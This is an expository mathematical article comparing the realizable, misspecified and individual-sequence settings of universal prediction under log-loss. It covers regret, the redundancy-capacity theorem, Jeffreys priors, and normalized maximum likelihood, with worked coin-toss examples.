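# Realizable, misspecified and individual-sequence settings in universal prediction and learning theory

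## What does each setting assume, and what counts as success?

Universal prediction is the study of forecasting with a collection of models without knowing which of them, if any, describes the data. Information theorists developed the subject alongside data compression, and learning theorists study much the same problem under other names. A typical theorem in either field guarantees that the forecaster will do almost as well as the best model in the collection.

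The value of a theorem's guarantee depends on what the theorem assumes about the data. In the realizable setting, one of the models in the collection generated the data. In the misspecified setting, the data come from a random source that may lie outside the collection. In the individual-sequence setting, the data are an arbitrary fixed sequence, with no assumption about where they came from.

The settings have different origins. Ryabko (2010), in *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases of the Sequence Prediction Problem*, traces the realizable one to Laplace, who considered independent tosses of a coin of unknown bias. Engineers met the same problem when they designed universal codes, which compress well without advance knowledge of the source. The individual-sequence setting owes much to Blackwell and Hannan's 1950s work on repeated games, where an opponent may choose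 the outcomes. The misspecified setting is common in statistics and computational learning theory. Merhav and Feder (1998), in *Universal Prediction*, compared the probabilistic and deterministic problems and found a rough duality: the probabilistic theory restricts the data but not the choice of predictor, while the deterministic theory restricts only the predictors that serve as a standard.

### A forecaster and a coin

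Someone tosses a coin $n$ times. Before each toss the forecaster states a probability of heads, and may use all the earlier results in doing so. Write $y_t = 1$ for heads on toss $t$ and $y_t = 0$ for tails, $y^n$ for the whole sequence, and $q(y_t \mid y^{t-1})$ for the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that then occurred. The standard of comparison is the set of coins with a fixed bias. For each $\theta$ between 0 and 1 there is a model $P_\theta$ that gives heads probability $\theta$ on every toss, so that a sequence with $k$ heads gets

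$$P_\theta(y^n) = \theta^k (1-\theta)^{n-k}.$$

Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero shows that the best bias for a given sequence is $k/n$, the observed frequency of heads.

The penalty on each toss is the log-loss, $-\log q(y_t \mid y^{t-1})$, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural (one bit is about 0.69 nats). A forecast of 1/2 has a loss of one bit whichever way the coin lands. A forecast of 0.8 for heads has a loss of 0.32 bits if the coin lands heads and 2.32 bits if it lands tails. The loss is infinite if the forecaster gave zero probability to what happened. This rules out using the frequency of heads so far as the forecast, because after an opening run of heads it gives tails zero probability. Laplace's rule avoids this by forecasting heads with probability (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2). Merhav and Feder derive it by averaging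 over all fixed-bias coins, with equal starting weight on every bias.

Suppose ten tosses give eight heads. The best fixed coin has bias 0.8 and a total loss of 7.22 bits. Laplace's rule, which isn't given the bias in advance, assigns the sequence probability $8!\,2!/11! = 1/495$. Its loss is 8.95 bits, 1.73 more than the best coin's, and is the same for any order of the heads and tails. Forecasting 1/2 on every toss has a loss of 10 bits.

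### One probability for the whole sequence

Adding up the step-by-step losses multiplies the probabilities inside the logarithm:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log q(y_t \mid y^{t-1}) = -\log \prod_{t=1}^{n} q(y_t \mid y^{t-1}) = -\log Q(y^n).$$

Here $Q$ is the probability that the forecaster's strategy assigns to the whole sequence. Conversely, given a distribution $Q$ over whole sequences, we can find the probability of an opening stretch $y^t$ by summing over all its continuations, and then forecast toss $t$ with $Q(y^t)/Q(y^{t-1})$. Under log-loss, choosing a forecasting strategy is therefore equivalent to choosing a distribution over sequences, so we use $Q$ for both below.

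This number is also a code length. A prefix code is a set of binary codewords none of which begins another, so a receiver can tell where each one ends. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explains that for every distribution $Q$ there is a prefix code that uses $-\log_2 Q(y^n)$ bits for the sequence $y^n$, rounded up to a whole number, and that every prefix code arises from some $Q$ (possibly one whose probabilities add up to less than 1). Rounding adds at most one bit over the entire sequence. A forecaster that predicts a file well can therefore be used to compress it well. Grünwald also cautions that using the code for $Q$ does not require believing that $Q$, or any distribution, generated the data, which matters for the individual-sequence setting.

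*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) stresses that a single distribution determines a code but a family of distributions does not. If the sender looks at the data and uses the code for the best-fitting coin, the receiver can't decode the message without knowing which coin that was. No single code can match the best coin on every sequence, because it would have to give each sequence at least the probability that its best coin gives it, and those probabilities add up to more than 1. Some overhead is therefore unavoidable, and the theory of regret is about how small it can be.

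### Why success has to be relative

No strategy can guarantee a small total loss without assumptions. Ryabko proves this by constructing a bad sequence for any strategy, in which each outcome is the one to which the strategy gives the lowest probability. With two possible outcomes, that probability is at most 1/2, so the total loss over $n$ steps is at least $n$ bits, no less than the loss from forecasting 1/2 every time. Merhav and Feder point out that every sequence also has a perfect predictor, namely the one with that sequence written into it. The best possible predictor in hindsight is therefore a useless standard unless the candidates are limited beforehand.

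The limited set of candidates is the *model class*, written $\Theta$. The *comparator* is its best member, and *regret* is the forecaster's total loss minus the comparator's. On a single sequence that is

$$\log \frac{\max_\theta P_\theta(y^n)}{Q(y^n)}.$$

The forecaster does not have to belong to the class. For example, Laplace's rule is outside the class of coins with a fixed bias, because its forecast changes from toss to toss.

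If a random source $P$ generates the data, the natural quantity is the expected loss, and the distance that goes with it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(P\|Q) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\log \frac{P(Y^n)}{Q(Y^n)}\right],$$

the expected extra log-loss from forecasting with $Q$ when $P$ is true. It is never negative. Because the logarithm is concave, $\mathbb{E}_P[\log (Q/P)] \le \log \mathbb{E}_P[Q/P] \le \log 1 = 0$. So nobody can beat the true source on average, and a forecaster who knew it could do no better than to quote its probabilities. The divergence between two distributions over sequences also equals the sum of the expected divergences between their forecasts on each toss, which is why one number can cover the whole run.

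When $P$ is outside the model class, the comparator is the model with the smallest divergence from it, $\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta D(P\|P_\theta)$, called the *KL projection* of $P$ on the class. For example, if the class contains only coins with bias between 0.4 and 0.6 and the true coin has bias 0.8, the projection is the coin with bias 0.6. On average, it loses 0.132 bits per toss more than the true probabilities would, or 132 bits over a thousand tosses. Regret is measured against the projection, so it does not include those bits. A forecaster using Laplace's rule would soon predict a probability near 0.8 and would have negative regret, because its predictions would be better than the projection's.

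### One formula for the three settings

Besides the model class, a theorem needs a *data class* $\Phi$, the set of sources that may generate the data. The two are easy to run together because their members are objects of the same kind: as Ryabko observes, a probability distribution over sequences can act as a generator of data and as a predictor of them. Keeping them apart lets one expression hold all three settings. Feder and Polyanskiy (2021), in *Sequential prediction under log-loss and misspecification*, write it as

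$$\min_{Q}\ \max_{P\in\Phi}\ \max_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Y^n\sim P}\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(Y^n)}{Q(Y^n)}\right].$$

It reads most easily from the inside out. The logarithm is the forecaster's loss minus the loss of model $\theta$, and the expectation averages it over the data. The maximum over $\theta$ selects the model with the smallest expected loss, which is the KL projection of $P$. The maximum over $P$ selects the source on which the forecaster comes off worst. Finally the minimum over $Q$ selects the strategy whose worst case is mildest. Multiplying and dividing by $P(Y^n)$ inside the logarithm turns the whole thing into

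$$\min_Q \max_{P\in\Phi}\ \Big[D(P\|Q) - \min_{\theta\in\Theta} D(P\|P_\theta)\Big],$$

provided both divergences are finite. The forecaster's distance from the truth counts only so far as it exceeds the distance of the class.

When $\Phi = \Theta$, the source is one of the models, so the second divergence is zero and the expression reduces to the realizable regret $C_n = \min_Q \max_\theta D(P_\theta\|Q)$.

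With a larger $\Phi$, the value is the misspecified regret $F_n$. The most important case for learning theory is when $\Phi$ contains all i.i.d. sources, which draw each outcome independently from the same distribution. If the model class already contains coins of every bias, this adds nothing, since every i.i.d. source of heads and tails is such a coin. Misspecification matters when the class omits some biases, as in the example above, or when the tosses depend on one another. It also matters when the outcomes vary in ways the models don't allow, such as measurements with extreme outliers under a Gaussian model.

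With $\Phi$ equal to all distributions over sequences, the randomness drops out. For a given $Q$ and $\theta$, the expectation is a weighted average over sequences, so it cannot exceed the value on the worst sequence, and $\Phi$ contains the source that produces that sequence with certainty. The maximum over sources thus becomes a maximum over sequences, and the result is the individual-sequence regret,

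$$\Gamma_n = \min_Q \max_{y^n} \log\frac{\max_\theta P_\theta(y^n)}{Q(y^n)}.$$

| Setting | Data class Φ | Comparator | Smallest regret | Names elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realizable | the model class itself | the true source | $C_n$ | well-specified, stochastic |
| Misspecified | a larger set, often all i.i.d. sources | KL projection of the source | $F_n$ | agnostic, distribution-free |
| Individual-sequence | all distributions, in effect all sequences | best fit to the sequence in hindsight | $\Gamma_n$ | deterministic, worst-case |

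*Misspecified Universal Learning* (Vituri and Feder, 2026) treats the misspecified setting as the general theory, with the realizable and individual-sequence settings as its extremes.

The ordering $C_n \le F_n \le \Gamma_n$ holds as long as each data class contains the one before it. For any fixed strategy $Q$, adding sources cannot lower the maximum, so the ordering still holds when the forecaster picks the best $Q$. This argument doesn't show how large the gaps are. Merhav and Feder report that $C_n$ and $\Gamma_n$ both grow like $\tfrac{k}{2}\log n$ for smooth classes with $k$ parameters, and that the gap can be much wider for richer classes.

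Part of any gap comes from the comparator. If the coin in the earlier example, which gave eight heads in ten tosses, was in fact fair, then the comparator in the realizable setting is the fair coin, with a loss of 10 bits. Laplace's rule beats it by 1.05 bits on this lucky sequence. In the individual-sequence setting, the comparator is the coin of bias 0.8, chosen after seeing the tosses, and Laplace's rule trails it by 1.73 bits. Laplace's rule makes the same forecasts in both cases. Feder and Polyanskiy argue that this is the right way to see the difference between $F_n$ and $\Gamma_n$ in general. In their view, dropping the i.i.d. assumption makes the standard harder to match because the comparator can then depend on the actual data, not only on their distribution.

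### Small regret, bad forecasts

Low regret means only that a forecaster did nearly as well as the best member of its comparison class, which may itself forecast badly. Suppose 1,000 coin tosses alternate strictly between heads and tails. The best fixed coin is the fair one, which loses 1,000 bits. Laplace's rule loses about 1,004.7, so its regret is under five bits, or about 0.005 bits per toss, which is very good by the standard of this theory. Yet its forecasts hover around 1/2 to the end. Against a class whose forecasts can depend on the previous toss, its regret would be about 1,000 bits. An individual-sequence regret bound applies in full to this sequence, but it doesn't guarantee that the forecasts are useful.

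Ryabko distinguishes two prediction problems for a forecaster with an imperfect class. The first assumes that the truth lies outside the class but some member still predicts it well, with an average KL divergence per outcome that shrinks to zero. Someone who fits Markov chains (models in which the next outcome depends only on the last few) to data that are not quite Markov is usually assuming this. The second assumes nothing and requires the forecaster only to do as well as the best member, however badly that member does. Under average KL divergence, the first problem is strictly harder than the realizable one, and the second is strictly harder than the first.

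### "Realizable" in classification

In classification, "realizable" has a narrower meaning. A hypothesis is a function that maps each input to a label, and the loss is usually 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)* (Dughmi, 2025) gives the standard definitions for the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) model, which Valiant proposed in 1984. Training and test examples come independently from one unknown distribution. The setting is realizable if some hypothesis in the class has zero expected loss. The learner must then output a predictor with error at most $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training sample. In the agnostic setting, the distribution is arbitrary, and the learner's error may exceed that of the best hypothesis in the class by at most $\epsilon$.

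An information theorist would call a fair coin realizable, even though the best forecast has an expected log loss of one bit per toss. A learning theorist who wanted to predict the exact result of each toss would call the same problem agnostic. The two would also differ over labels that a known rule produces and chance then flips one time in ten, because no rule fits all the labels but a probability model that includes the flipping can describe them correctly. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) lists such noise among the reasons for agnostic learning, along with labels that contradict one another and relationships the class cannot express.

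The label "PAC" is also used for different settings. Valiant's original model is realizable, but Feder and Polyanskiy use "PAC" for the regret over all i.i.d. sources, which is the agnostic case. PAC learning and universal prediction also measure success differently. PAC bounds hold with high probability and concern one prediction after a batch of training data, whereas $C_n$, $F_n$ and $\Gamma_n$ as defined here add up the loss over all $n$ outcomes, with an expectation in the first two and a worst case in the third.

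## What does prediction cost when the truth is in the model class?

To keep the realizable regret $C_n$ small, a forecaster needs a single strategy $Q$ whose divergence $D(P_\theta\|Q)$ is small for every model in the class. This can be easy even when the models are far apart. Merhav and Feder consider a class of two sources, one that produces only heads and one that produces only tails, so the divergence between them is infinite. A forecaster who gives heads probability 1/2 on the first toss, and then predicts with certainty that the first result will repeat, loses one bit in total under either source, however long the sequence.

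That strategy is a *Bayesian mixture*, which averages the models with prior weights $w(\theta)$:

$$Q_w(y^n) = \int P_\theta(y^n)\, w(\theta)\, d\theta.$$

A mixture forecasts the next outcome by averaging the models' forecasts, with weights that Bayes' rule has shifted toward the models that predicted well so far. Merhav and Feder report that for any strategy that isn't a mixture, some mixture has a divergence at least as small from every model in the class. A forecaster therefore needs to consider only mixtures and find the right initial weights.

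### The redundancy-capacity theorem

Suppose for a moment that someone draws $\theta$ at random from $w$ and then draws the data from $P_\theta$. Any strategy $Q$ has an average regret under this scheme. Writing $\log (P_\theta/Q)$ as $\log (P_\theta/Q_w) + \log (Q_w/Q)$ and averaging gives

$$\int w(\theta)\, D(P_\theta\|Q)\, d\theta = I_w(\theta;Y^n) + D(Q_w\|Q), \qquad I_w(\theta;Y^n) = \int w(\theta)\, D(P_\theta\|Q_w)\, d\theta.$$

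The last divergence appears because data drawn in two stages have the distribution $Q_w$. It is zero exactly when $Q = Q_w$, so the mixture is the best predictor when the prior is known. *Mutual Information, Metric Entropy, and Risk in Estimation of Probability Distributions* (Haussler and Opper, 1996) builds its theory on this identity. The quantity $I_w$ is the *mutual information* between the parameter and the data, which measures how much the data reveal about $\theta$. By the identity, it is also the average extra loss from not knowing $\theta$ in advance.

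The redundancy-capacity theorem states that

$$C_n = \max_w I_w(\theta;Y^n),$$

and that the mixture with the maximizing prior $w^*$ attains $C_n$. "Redundancy" is the coding theorists' word for regret in the realizable setting. "Capacity" is their word for the largest mutual information that a noisy channel can carry; here the parameter is the channel's input and the data are its output. Merhav and Feder credit the theorem to Gallager, and to Davisson and Leon-Garcia, Ryabko and others, who found it independently soon after. Feder and Polyanskiy add an earlier general result of Kemperman's from 1974: whenever $C_n$ is finite, exactly one strategy attains it. They also give a version for misspecified data, which subtracts from the mutual information a penalty for sources far from the class.

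The easy half of the proof shows that $C_n \ge I_w$ for every prior $w$. Any strategy's worst-case regret is at least its average regret under $w$, which is at least $I_w$.

For the other half, start from $w^*$ and move a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of its weight onto one model $\theta$. Call the new mixture $Q_\varepsilon$. The mutual information under the new prior is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\int w^*(\theta')\,D(P_{\theta'}\|Q_\varepsilon)\,d\theta' + \varepsilon\, D(P_\theta\|Q_\varepsilon).$$

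By the identity above, the integral is at least the maximum $I_{w^*}$. The whole expression can't exceed $I_{w^*}$, so $D(P_\theta\|Q_\varepsilon)$ can't either. Letting $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero shows that $Q_{w^*}$ has regret at most $I_{w^*}$ under every model. If some model had a larger regret, shifting weight to it would raise the mutual information above its maximum.

The theorem exchanges a minimum and a maximum. In the original problem, the forecaster commits to $Q$ and an opponent then picks the worst $\theta$. In the exchanged problem, the opponent commits to a prior over $\theta$ and the forecaster replies with the best $Q$. Both problems have the same value, provided the opponent may randomize, even though moving second is usually an advantage in a game.

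The prior $w^*$ is called *least favourable* because an opponent trying to maximize the forecaster's regret would choose it; it does not describe anyone's beliefs about the source. For a single toss and the class of all coins, the least favourable prior puts half its weight on a two-headed coin and half on a two-tailed one. The best reply is to forecast 1/2, which has a regret of one bit under either of these coins and none if the coin is fair. In general, every model given weight by the prior has the same regret, $C_n$, and no other model has more. The prior also changes with $n$, and for data with finitely many possible values it always puts all its weight on finitely many models. Computing it exactly is therefore hard, and a forecaster who uses it must know the length of the sequence beforehand.

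For a finite class of $N$ models, the uniform mixture gives every sequence at least $1/N$ of the probability that the true model gives it, so the regret is at most $\log N$. With sixteen models, the regret is at most four bits, even over an infinite sequence. Haussler and Opper show that the capacity $C_n$ rises to $\log N$ as the data become sufficient to tell the models apart. Merhav and Feder describe capacity as a measure of the effective number of distinct sources, because models that $n$ outcomes cannot distinguish add little to it.

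### Is the worst case typical?

A min-max value can be misleading if it depends on a few peculiar models. No positive lower bound can hold for all models, because a forecaster who predicts with $P_{\theta_0}$ has zero regret when $\theta_0$ is true. Merhav and Feder (1995) proved in *A strong version of the redundancy-capacity theorem of universal coding* that, for any strategy and any $\varepsilon > 0$, the regret is at least $(1-\varepsilon)C_n$ for all models except a set whose weight under $w^*$ tends to zero. Rissanen had shown this earlier for smooth parametric families.

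"Most" in this theorem is measured by the least favourable prior, which could put much of its weight on odd models, as the single toss shows. *Hierarchical Universal Coding* (Feder and Merhav, 1998) extends the theorem to any prior $w$, showing that no strategy does much better than the mixture $Q_w$ except on a set of models with small total weight under $w$.

*The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling* (Barron, Rissanen and Yu, 1998) gives a short argument of the same kind for individual sequences of outcomes. If $\theta$ is drawn from $w$, the data have distribution $Q_w$, and the expected value of $Q/Q_w$ is at most 1 for any rival $Q$. By Markov's inequality, the rival beats the mixture by $c$ or more bits with probability at most $2^{-c}$, which is 1 in 1,024 for ten bits. Applying the inequality again over the prior shows that, for at least 31/32 of the models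 by prior weight, the probability of a ten-bit lead is less than 1 in 32.

### Smooth families with d parameters

For classes that vary smoothly with $d$ real parameters, Clarke and Barron found the value of $C_n$ almost exactly:

$$C_n = \frac{d}{2}\log\frac{n}{2\pi e} + \log\int\sqrt{\det I(\theta)}\,d\theta + o(1).$$

Here $I(\theta)$ with a single argument is the *Fisher information*, the expected curvature of the log-loss at the true parameter. For $d$ parameters it is a $d\times d$ matrix. It measures how sharply one outcome distinguishes nearby parameter values. The $o(1)$ term vanishes as $n$ grows, and the logarithms are natural, so the result is in nats.

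The formula can be understood as the logarithm of the number of distinguishable models. With one parameter, $n$ outcomes locate $\theta$ to within about $1/\sqrt{nI(\theta)}$, so the number of distinguishable models is proportional to $\int\sqrt{nI(\theta)}\,d\theta$. Its logarithm is $\tfrac12\log n + \log\int\sqrt{I(\theta)}\,d\theta$, up to a constant. Each further parameter adds another $\tfrac12\log n$. The constant $2\pi e$ comes from the roughly Gaussian uncertainty about $\theta$ that remains after $n$ outcomes.

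A Gaussian with known unit variance and a mean somewhere in an interval of length $L$ has Fisher information 1, so the regret is about $\tfrac12\log(n/2\pi e)+\log L$. Doubling the range of possible means adds one bit to the regret, as does quadrupling the amount of data. If the mean can be any real number, the integral is infinite, and no strategy has a finite worst-case regret even though the class has only one parameter.

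The derivation uses Laplace's method for approximating integrals. With one parameter, the mixture probability of a sequence is the integral of $w(\theta)e^{\log P_\theta(y^n)}$. For large $n$ the integrand is a narrow peak around the best-fitting value $\hat\theta$. Near the peak, the log-likelihood is approximately $\log P_{\hat\theta}(y^n)-\tfrac n2 I(\hat\theta)(\theta-\hat\theta)^2$, which makes the integral Gaussian:

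$$Q_w(y^n)\approx P_{\hat\theta}(y^n)\,w(\hat\theta)\sqrt{\frac{2\pi}{nI(\hat\theta)}}.$$

Taking logarithms, the mixture loses $\tfrac12\log\frac{n}{2\pi}+\log\frac{\sqrt{I(\hat\theta)}}{w(\hat\theta)}$ more than the best fit. But the comparator in the realizable setting is the true model, and the best fit beats it a little by adapting to chance. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Universal compression* contains the calculation: the advantage averages half a nat per parameter. Subtracting it puts the $e$ into the formula:

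$$D(P_\theta\|Q_w)\approx\frac12\log\frac{n}{2\pi e}+\log\frac{\sqrt{I(\theta)}}{w(\theta)}.$$

Only the last term depends on the prior. It is the same for every $\theta$ when $w$ is the *Jeffreys prior*, which is proportional to $\sqrt{I(\theta)}$, or to $\sqrt{\det I(\theta)}$ when there are several parameters. In the one-parameter case the term then equals $\log\int\sqrt{I}$. Any other prior gives some models less weight than the Jeffreys prior does and has higher regret on them. Statisticians already used the Jeffreys prior because it doesn't depend on how the models are parametrized. For a coin, the Jeffreys formula gives the same distribution whether the parameter is the bias or its tenth power, while a uniform prior does not. Barron and colleagues describe the Jeffreys prior as the one that gives equal weight to small KL balls of equal radius, where a KL ball is the set of models within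 a given KL divergence of a central one.

Takeuchi and Barron (2024), in *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures*, explain that Clarke and Barron's theorem assumes the outcomes are independent draws from one distribution and the parameters lie in a closed, bounded set away from the edge of the parameter space. Laplace's approximation fails near an edge because the edge cuts off part of the integrand's peak. Priors that put slightly more weight there than the Jeffreys prior correct the problem.

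### What a coin costs

For a coin of bias $\theta$ the Fisher information is $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, and the integral of its square root from 0 to 1 is $\pi$. The Jeffreys prior is therefore $1/(\pi\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)})$, which is highest near 0 and 1. The resulting mixture has a simple sequential form, the *Krichevsky–Trofimov rule*: after $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, forecast heads with probability

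$$\frac{k+\tfrac12}{n+1}.$$

At $n=1000$ the formula gives $\tfrac12\log_2(1000/17.08)+\log_2\pi = 2.94+1.65$, or about 4.6 bits. Predicting a thousand tosses of a fair coin incurs a loss of 1,000 bits even for someone who knows the bias, so not knowing it adds less than half a percent. At a million tosses the extra loss is about 9.6 bits.

Laplace's rule, the mixture with a uniform prior, has the same leading term $\tfrac12\log n$. The rules differ in how they distribute the regret over the possible coins. The expected regrets after 1,000 tosses, in bits, are:

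| True bias | Krichevsky–Trofimov | Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| 0 | 5.8 | 10.0 |

Laplace's rule does better than the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule for any bias between about 0.11 and 0.89, and much worse for extreme biases. The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule performs almost equally well at all biases except those very close to 0 or 1, where its extra 1.2 bits are the boundary effect that Takeuchi and Barron describe. Laplace's rule is the better choice for someone with good reason to expect a roughly fair coin. Merhav and Feder conclude that the choice of prior matters little for parametric classes and can be made for convenience, which is reasonable if a few bits are unimportant.

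The factor $\tfrac12$ in front of $\log n$ depends on smoothness. Haussler and Opper analyze the class of exponential distributions that start abruptly at an unknown point $\theta$. The smallest observation locates $\theta$ to within about $1/n$, rather than $1/\sqrt n$, so one can tell many more models apart. The regret therefore grows like $\log n$, twice the usual rate.

### Classes with infinitely many parameters

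A class such as "all densities on the unit interval with slope at most 1" has no finite list of parameters, and $\frac d2\log n$ is then meaningless. The counting idea still works. Yang and Barron (1999), in *Information-Theoretic Determination of Minimax Rates of Convergence*, choose a finite list of $N(\varepsilon)$ distributions such that every model in the class has divergence at most $\varepsilon^2$ per outcome from one on the list. In other words, they cover the class with $N(\varepsilon)$ KL balls. The forecaster then uses the uniform mixture $Q$ over the list. Its probability for any sequence is at least $1/N(\varepsilon)$ times that of the listed distribution $\bar\theta$ nearest the truth. For independent outcomes this gives

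$$D(P_\theta\|Q)\le\log N(\varepsilon)+D(P_\theta\|P_{\bar\theta})\le\log N(\varepsilon)+n\varepsilon^2.$$

A finer list makes $n\varepsilon^2$ smaller and $\log N(\varepsilon)$ larger. Choosing the radius $\varepsilon$ at which they are equal gives the best bound up to a factor of two.

One example is the class of densities on the unit interval with slopes between $-1$ and $1$ and values bounded away from zero. If we divide the interval into $1/\varepsilon$ cells, every such density is within a constant times $\varepsilon$ of a step function that moves up by $\varepsilon$, down by $\varepsilon$ or not at all from one cell to the next. There are about $3^{1/\varepsilon}$ such step functions, so $\log N(\varepsilon)$ is of order $1/\varepsilon$. Because the densities are bounded away from zero, an error of order $\varepsilon$ in the density causes a divergence of order $\varepsilon^2$ per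 outcome. Balancing $\log N(\varepsilon)$ against the total divergence over $n$ outcomes, $1/\varepsilon=n\varepsilon^2$, gives $\varepsilon=n^{-1/3}$ and a regret of order $n^{1/3}$. Leaving constants aside, that is 10 nats at a thousand outcomes and 100 at a million. The regret per outcome still goes to zero, but much more slowly than for a coin.

In general, if $\log N(\varepsilon)$ grows like $\varepsilon^{-\alpha}$, the same calculation gives a regret of order $n^{\alpha/(\alpha+2)}$. Haussler and Opper prove that no strategy can do better, up to constant factors, when the ratios between the models' densities are bounded. They put a uniform prior on the largest set of well-separated models in the class. Once $n$ is large enough to tell these models apart, the mutual information is close to the logarithm of their number, and by the redundancy-capacity theorem $C_n$ is at least as large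 as the mutual information.

Without the boundedness condition, counting Hellinger balls can underestimate regret. Haussler and Opper measure separation by the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities and stays finite even when the KL divergence is infinite. They construct a class in which model $\theta$ (an integer from 3 upward) produces the outcome $\theta$ with probability $1/\log\theta$ and the outcome 1 otherwise. The ball count gives a regret estimate of order $\sqrt n$, but the true regret grows in proportion to $n$. A forecaster who does not know $\theta$ loses roughly $\log\theta$ nats when it first appears. This happens with probability $1/\log\theta$ on each step, so the expected loss is about one nat per step until then, and the expected wait exceeds any given $n$ when $\theta$ is large enough. No strategy's worst-case regret per outcome shrinks to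 zero, even though the data always come from a model in the class.

### Forecasts that converge to the true probabilities

Because the comparator here is the truth, the regret is itself a sum of forecast errors:

$$D(P_\theta\|Q)=\sum_{t=1}^n\mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(P_\theta(\cdot\mid Y^{t-1})\,\big\|\,Q(\cdot\mid Y^{t-1})\big)\Big]\le C_n$$

for the optimal $Q$. If $C_n/n$ tends to zero, the average forecast error does too. Low regret with poor forecasts, as on the alternating tosses of the earlier example, can't arise here, because that source lies outside the class.

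For a finite class, the total expected divergence stays bounded. With sixteen coin models it is at most four bits over any number of tosses, so the expected number of tosses on which the divergence exceeds 0.01 bits is at most 400. On all other tosses, the forecast is within 0.06 of the true probability by Pinsker's inequality, which bounds differences in probability in terms of the KL divergence. For smooth classes the total grows without bound, but slowly. Barron and colleagues note that the error of the $t$-th forecast is about $d/2t$ nats for a good estimator, and summing these errors recovers $\tfrac d2\log n$. Yang and Barron average the successive forecasts into a single density estimate with an expected divergence of at most $C_n/n$, which leads to the batch versions of the problem.

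Some classes are too rich for any single rate to hold for every source. Merhav and Feder give as an example the class of all stationary ergodic sources, whose statistics don't change over time and show up in any single long sequence. The best possible guarantee for such classes is *weak universality*, which means that the regret per outcome tends to zero for each source, but at a speed that depends on the source, so no sample size guarantees a small regret per outcome for every source in the class.

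## What can be guaranteed when nothing is assumed about the data?

A forecaster can guarantee low regret on every possible sequence, and for a finite or countable class the proof takes two lines. Give model $i$ the weight $w_i$ and predict with the mixture $Q=\sum_j w_jP_j$. No term of the sum is negative, so

$$Q(y^n)\ \ge\ w_i\,P_i(y^n),\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \log\frac{P_i(y^n)}{Q(y^n)}\ \le\ \log\frac1{w_i}.$$

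The bound holds for every sequence and every model at once, and it doesn't involve a source. The four-bit limit for sixteen equally weighted models, given earlier for a source in the class, therefore holds even if an opponent who knows the method picks the data. The $P_i$ don't have to describe how the data arise, either. Any forecasting strategy defines a distribution over sequences, so they could be sixteen weather services whose forecasts the forecaster sees each morning. Szpankowski and Weinberger (2012) call probability distributions in this setting "mere tools" for describing coding strategies. The list of models can also be infinite. For example, the weights $w_i = 1/(i(i+1))$ add up to 1, and with them the forecaster's loss exceeds the thousandth model's by at most 20 bits.

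For the class of all coins the bound says nothing, because a smooth prior gives each single coin zero weight. Laplace's rule can be checked directly. It gives a sequence with $k$ heads the probability $1/\big((n+1)\binom nk\big)$, so the best coin's advantage is

$$\log\Big[(n+1)\binom nk\big(\tfrac kn\big)^k\big(1-\tfrac kn\big)^{n-k}\Big].$$

The bracket is $n+1$ times the probability that the best coin produces exactly $k$ heads, and that probability is at most 1. Laplace's regret is therefore at most $\log(n+1)$ on any sequence, or about 10 bits for a thousand tosses, with equality only when all the tosses are the same.

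### Shtarkov's predictor

Shtarkov found the strategy with the smallest worst-case regret in 1987. Write $M(y^n)=\max_\theta P_\theta(y^n)$ for the best likelihood that any model gives the sequence. These values add up to more than 1, which is why no code can match the best model on every sequence, but dividing by their sum $S_n$ makes them a probability distribution:

$$Q_{\rm NML}(y^n)=\frac{M(y^n)}{S_n},\qquad S_n=\sum_{y^n}M(y^n).$$

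This is the *normalized maximum likelihood* (NML) predictor. Its regret is $\log (M/Q_{\rm NML})=\log S_n$ on every sequence. Any other strategy $Q$ also has probabilities that add up to 1, so it must give some sequence less than NML does, and on that sequence its regret is more than $\log S_n$. Hence NML is the only optimal strategy, and

$$\Gamma_n=\log S_n .$$

For two coin tosses, the best coin for HH is two-headed and gives it probability 1. The best coin for HT is fair and gives it 1/4. The sum is $1+1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14=2.5$, so $\Gamma_2=\log_2 2.5=1.32$ bits. The regrets of three strategies, in bits, are:

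| Sequence | Best coin's probability | NML probability | NML regret | Krichevsky–Trofimov regret | Laplace regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH or TT | 1 | 0.4 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.58 |
| HT or TH | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1.32 | 1.00 | 0.58 |

With three tosses, the six mixed sequences each have a best likelihood of 4/27. The sum is $2+\tfrac{24}{27}=\tfrac{26}{9}$, and $\Gamma_3=1.53$ bits.

The toss-by-toss forecasts of NML depend on the sequence length $n$, so the forecaster must know $n$ in advance. After one head, for example, NML forecasts another with probability 0.8 for $n=2$ and $31/39\approx0.795$ for $n=3$. Each forecast also requires a sum over all possible continuations. *Achievability of Asymptotic Minimax Regret in Online and Batch Prediction* (Watanabe, Roos and Myllymäki, 2013) studies easier strategies that come close to the optimum, and reports that several new ones beat earlier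 ones on short sequences.

For a finite class, the largest of $N$ likelihoods is at most their sum, so $S_n\le N$ and $\Gamma_n\le\log N$, which is the same as the mixture bound. Equality requires that no two models give positive probability to the same sequence. When models overlap, the regret is smaller. For one toss and two coins of bias 0.4 and 0.6, $S_1=1.2$ and the regret is 0.26 bits.

*Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (2026) applies the theorem to models that answer a fixed list of yes-or-no questions. If the models answer with certainty, every best likelihood is 0 or 1, so $S_n$ is the number of different answer sequences the class can produce. That number is at most $(n+1)^v$, where $v$ is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of questions on which its members give every possible combination of answers. With $v=3$ and a thousand questions, the regret is at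 most 30 bits, however many models the class contains. This bound requires the questions to be known in advance. *Sequential Probability Assignment with Contexts* (2024) uses a more complicated sum for questions that arrive one at a time.

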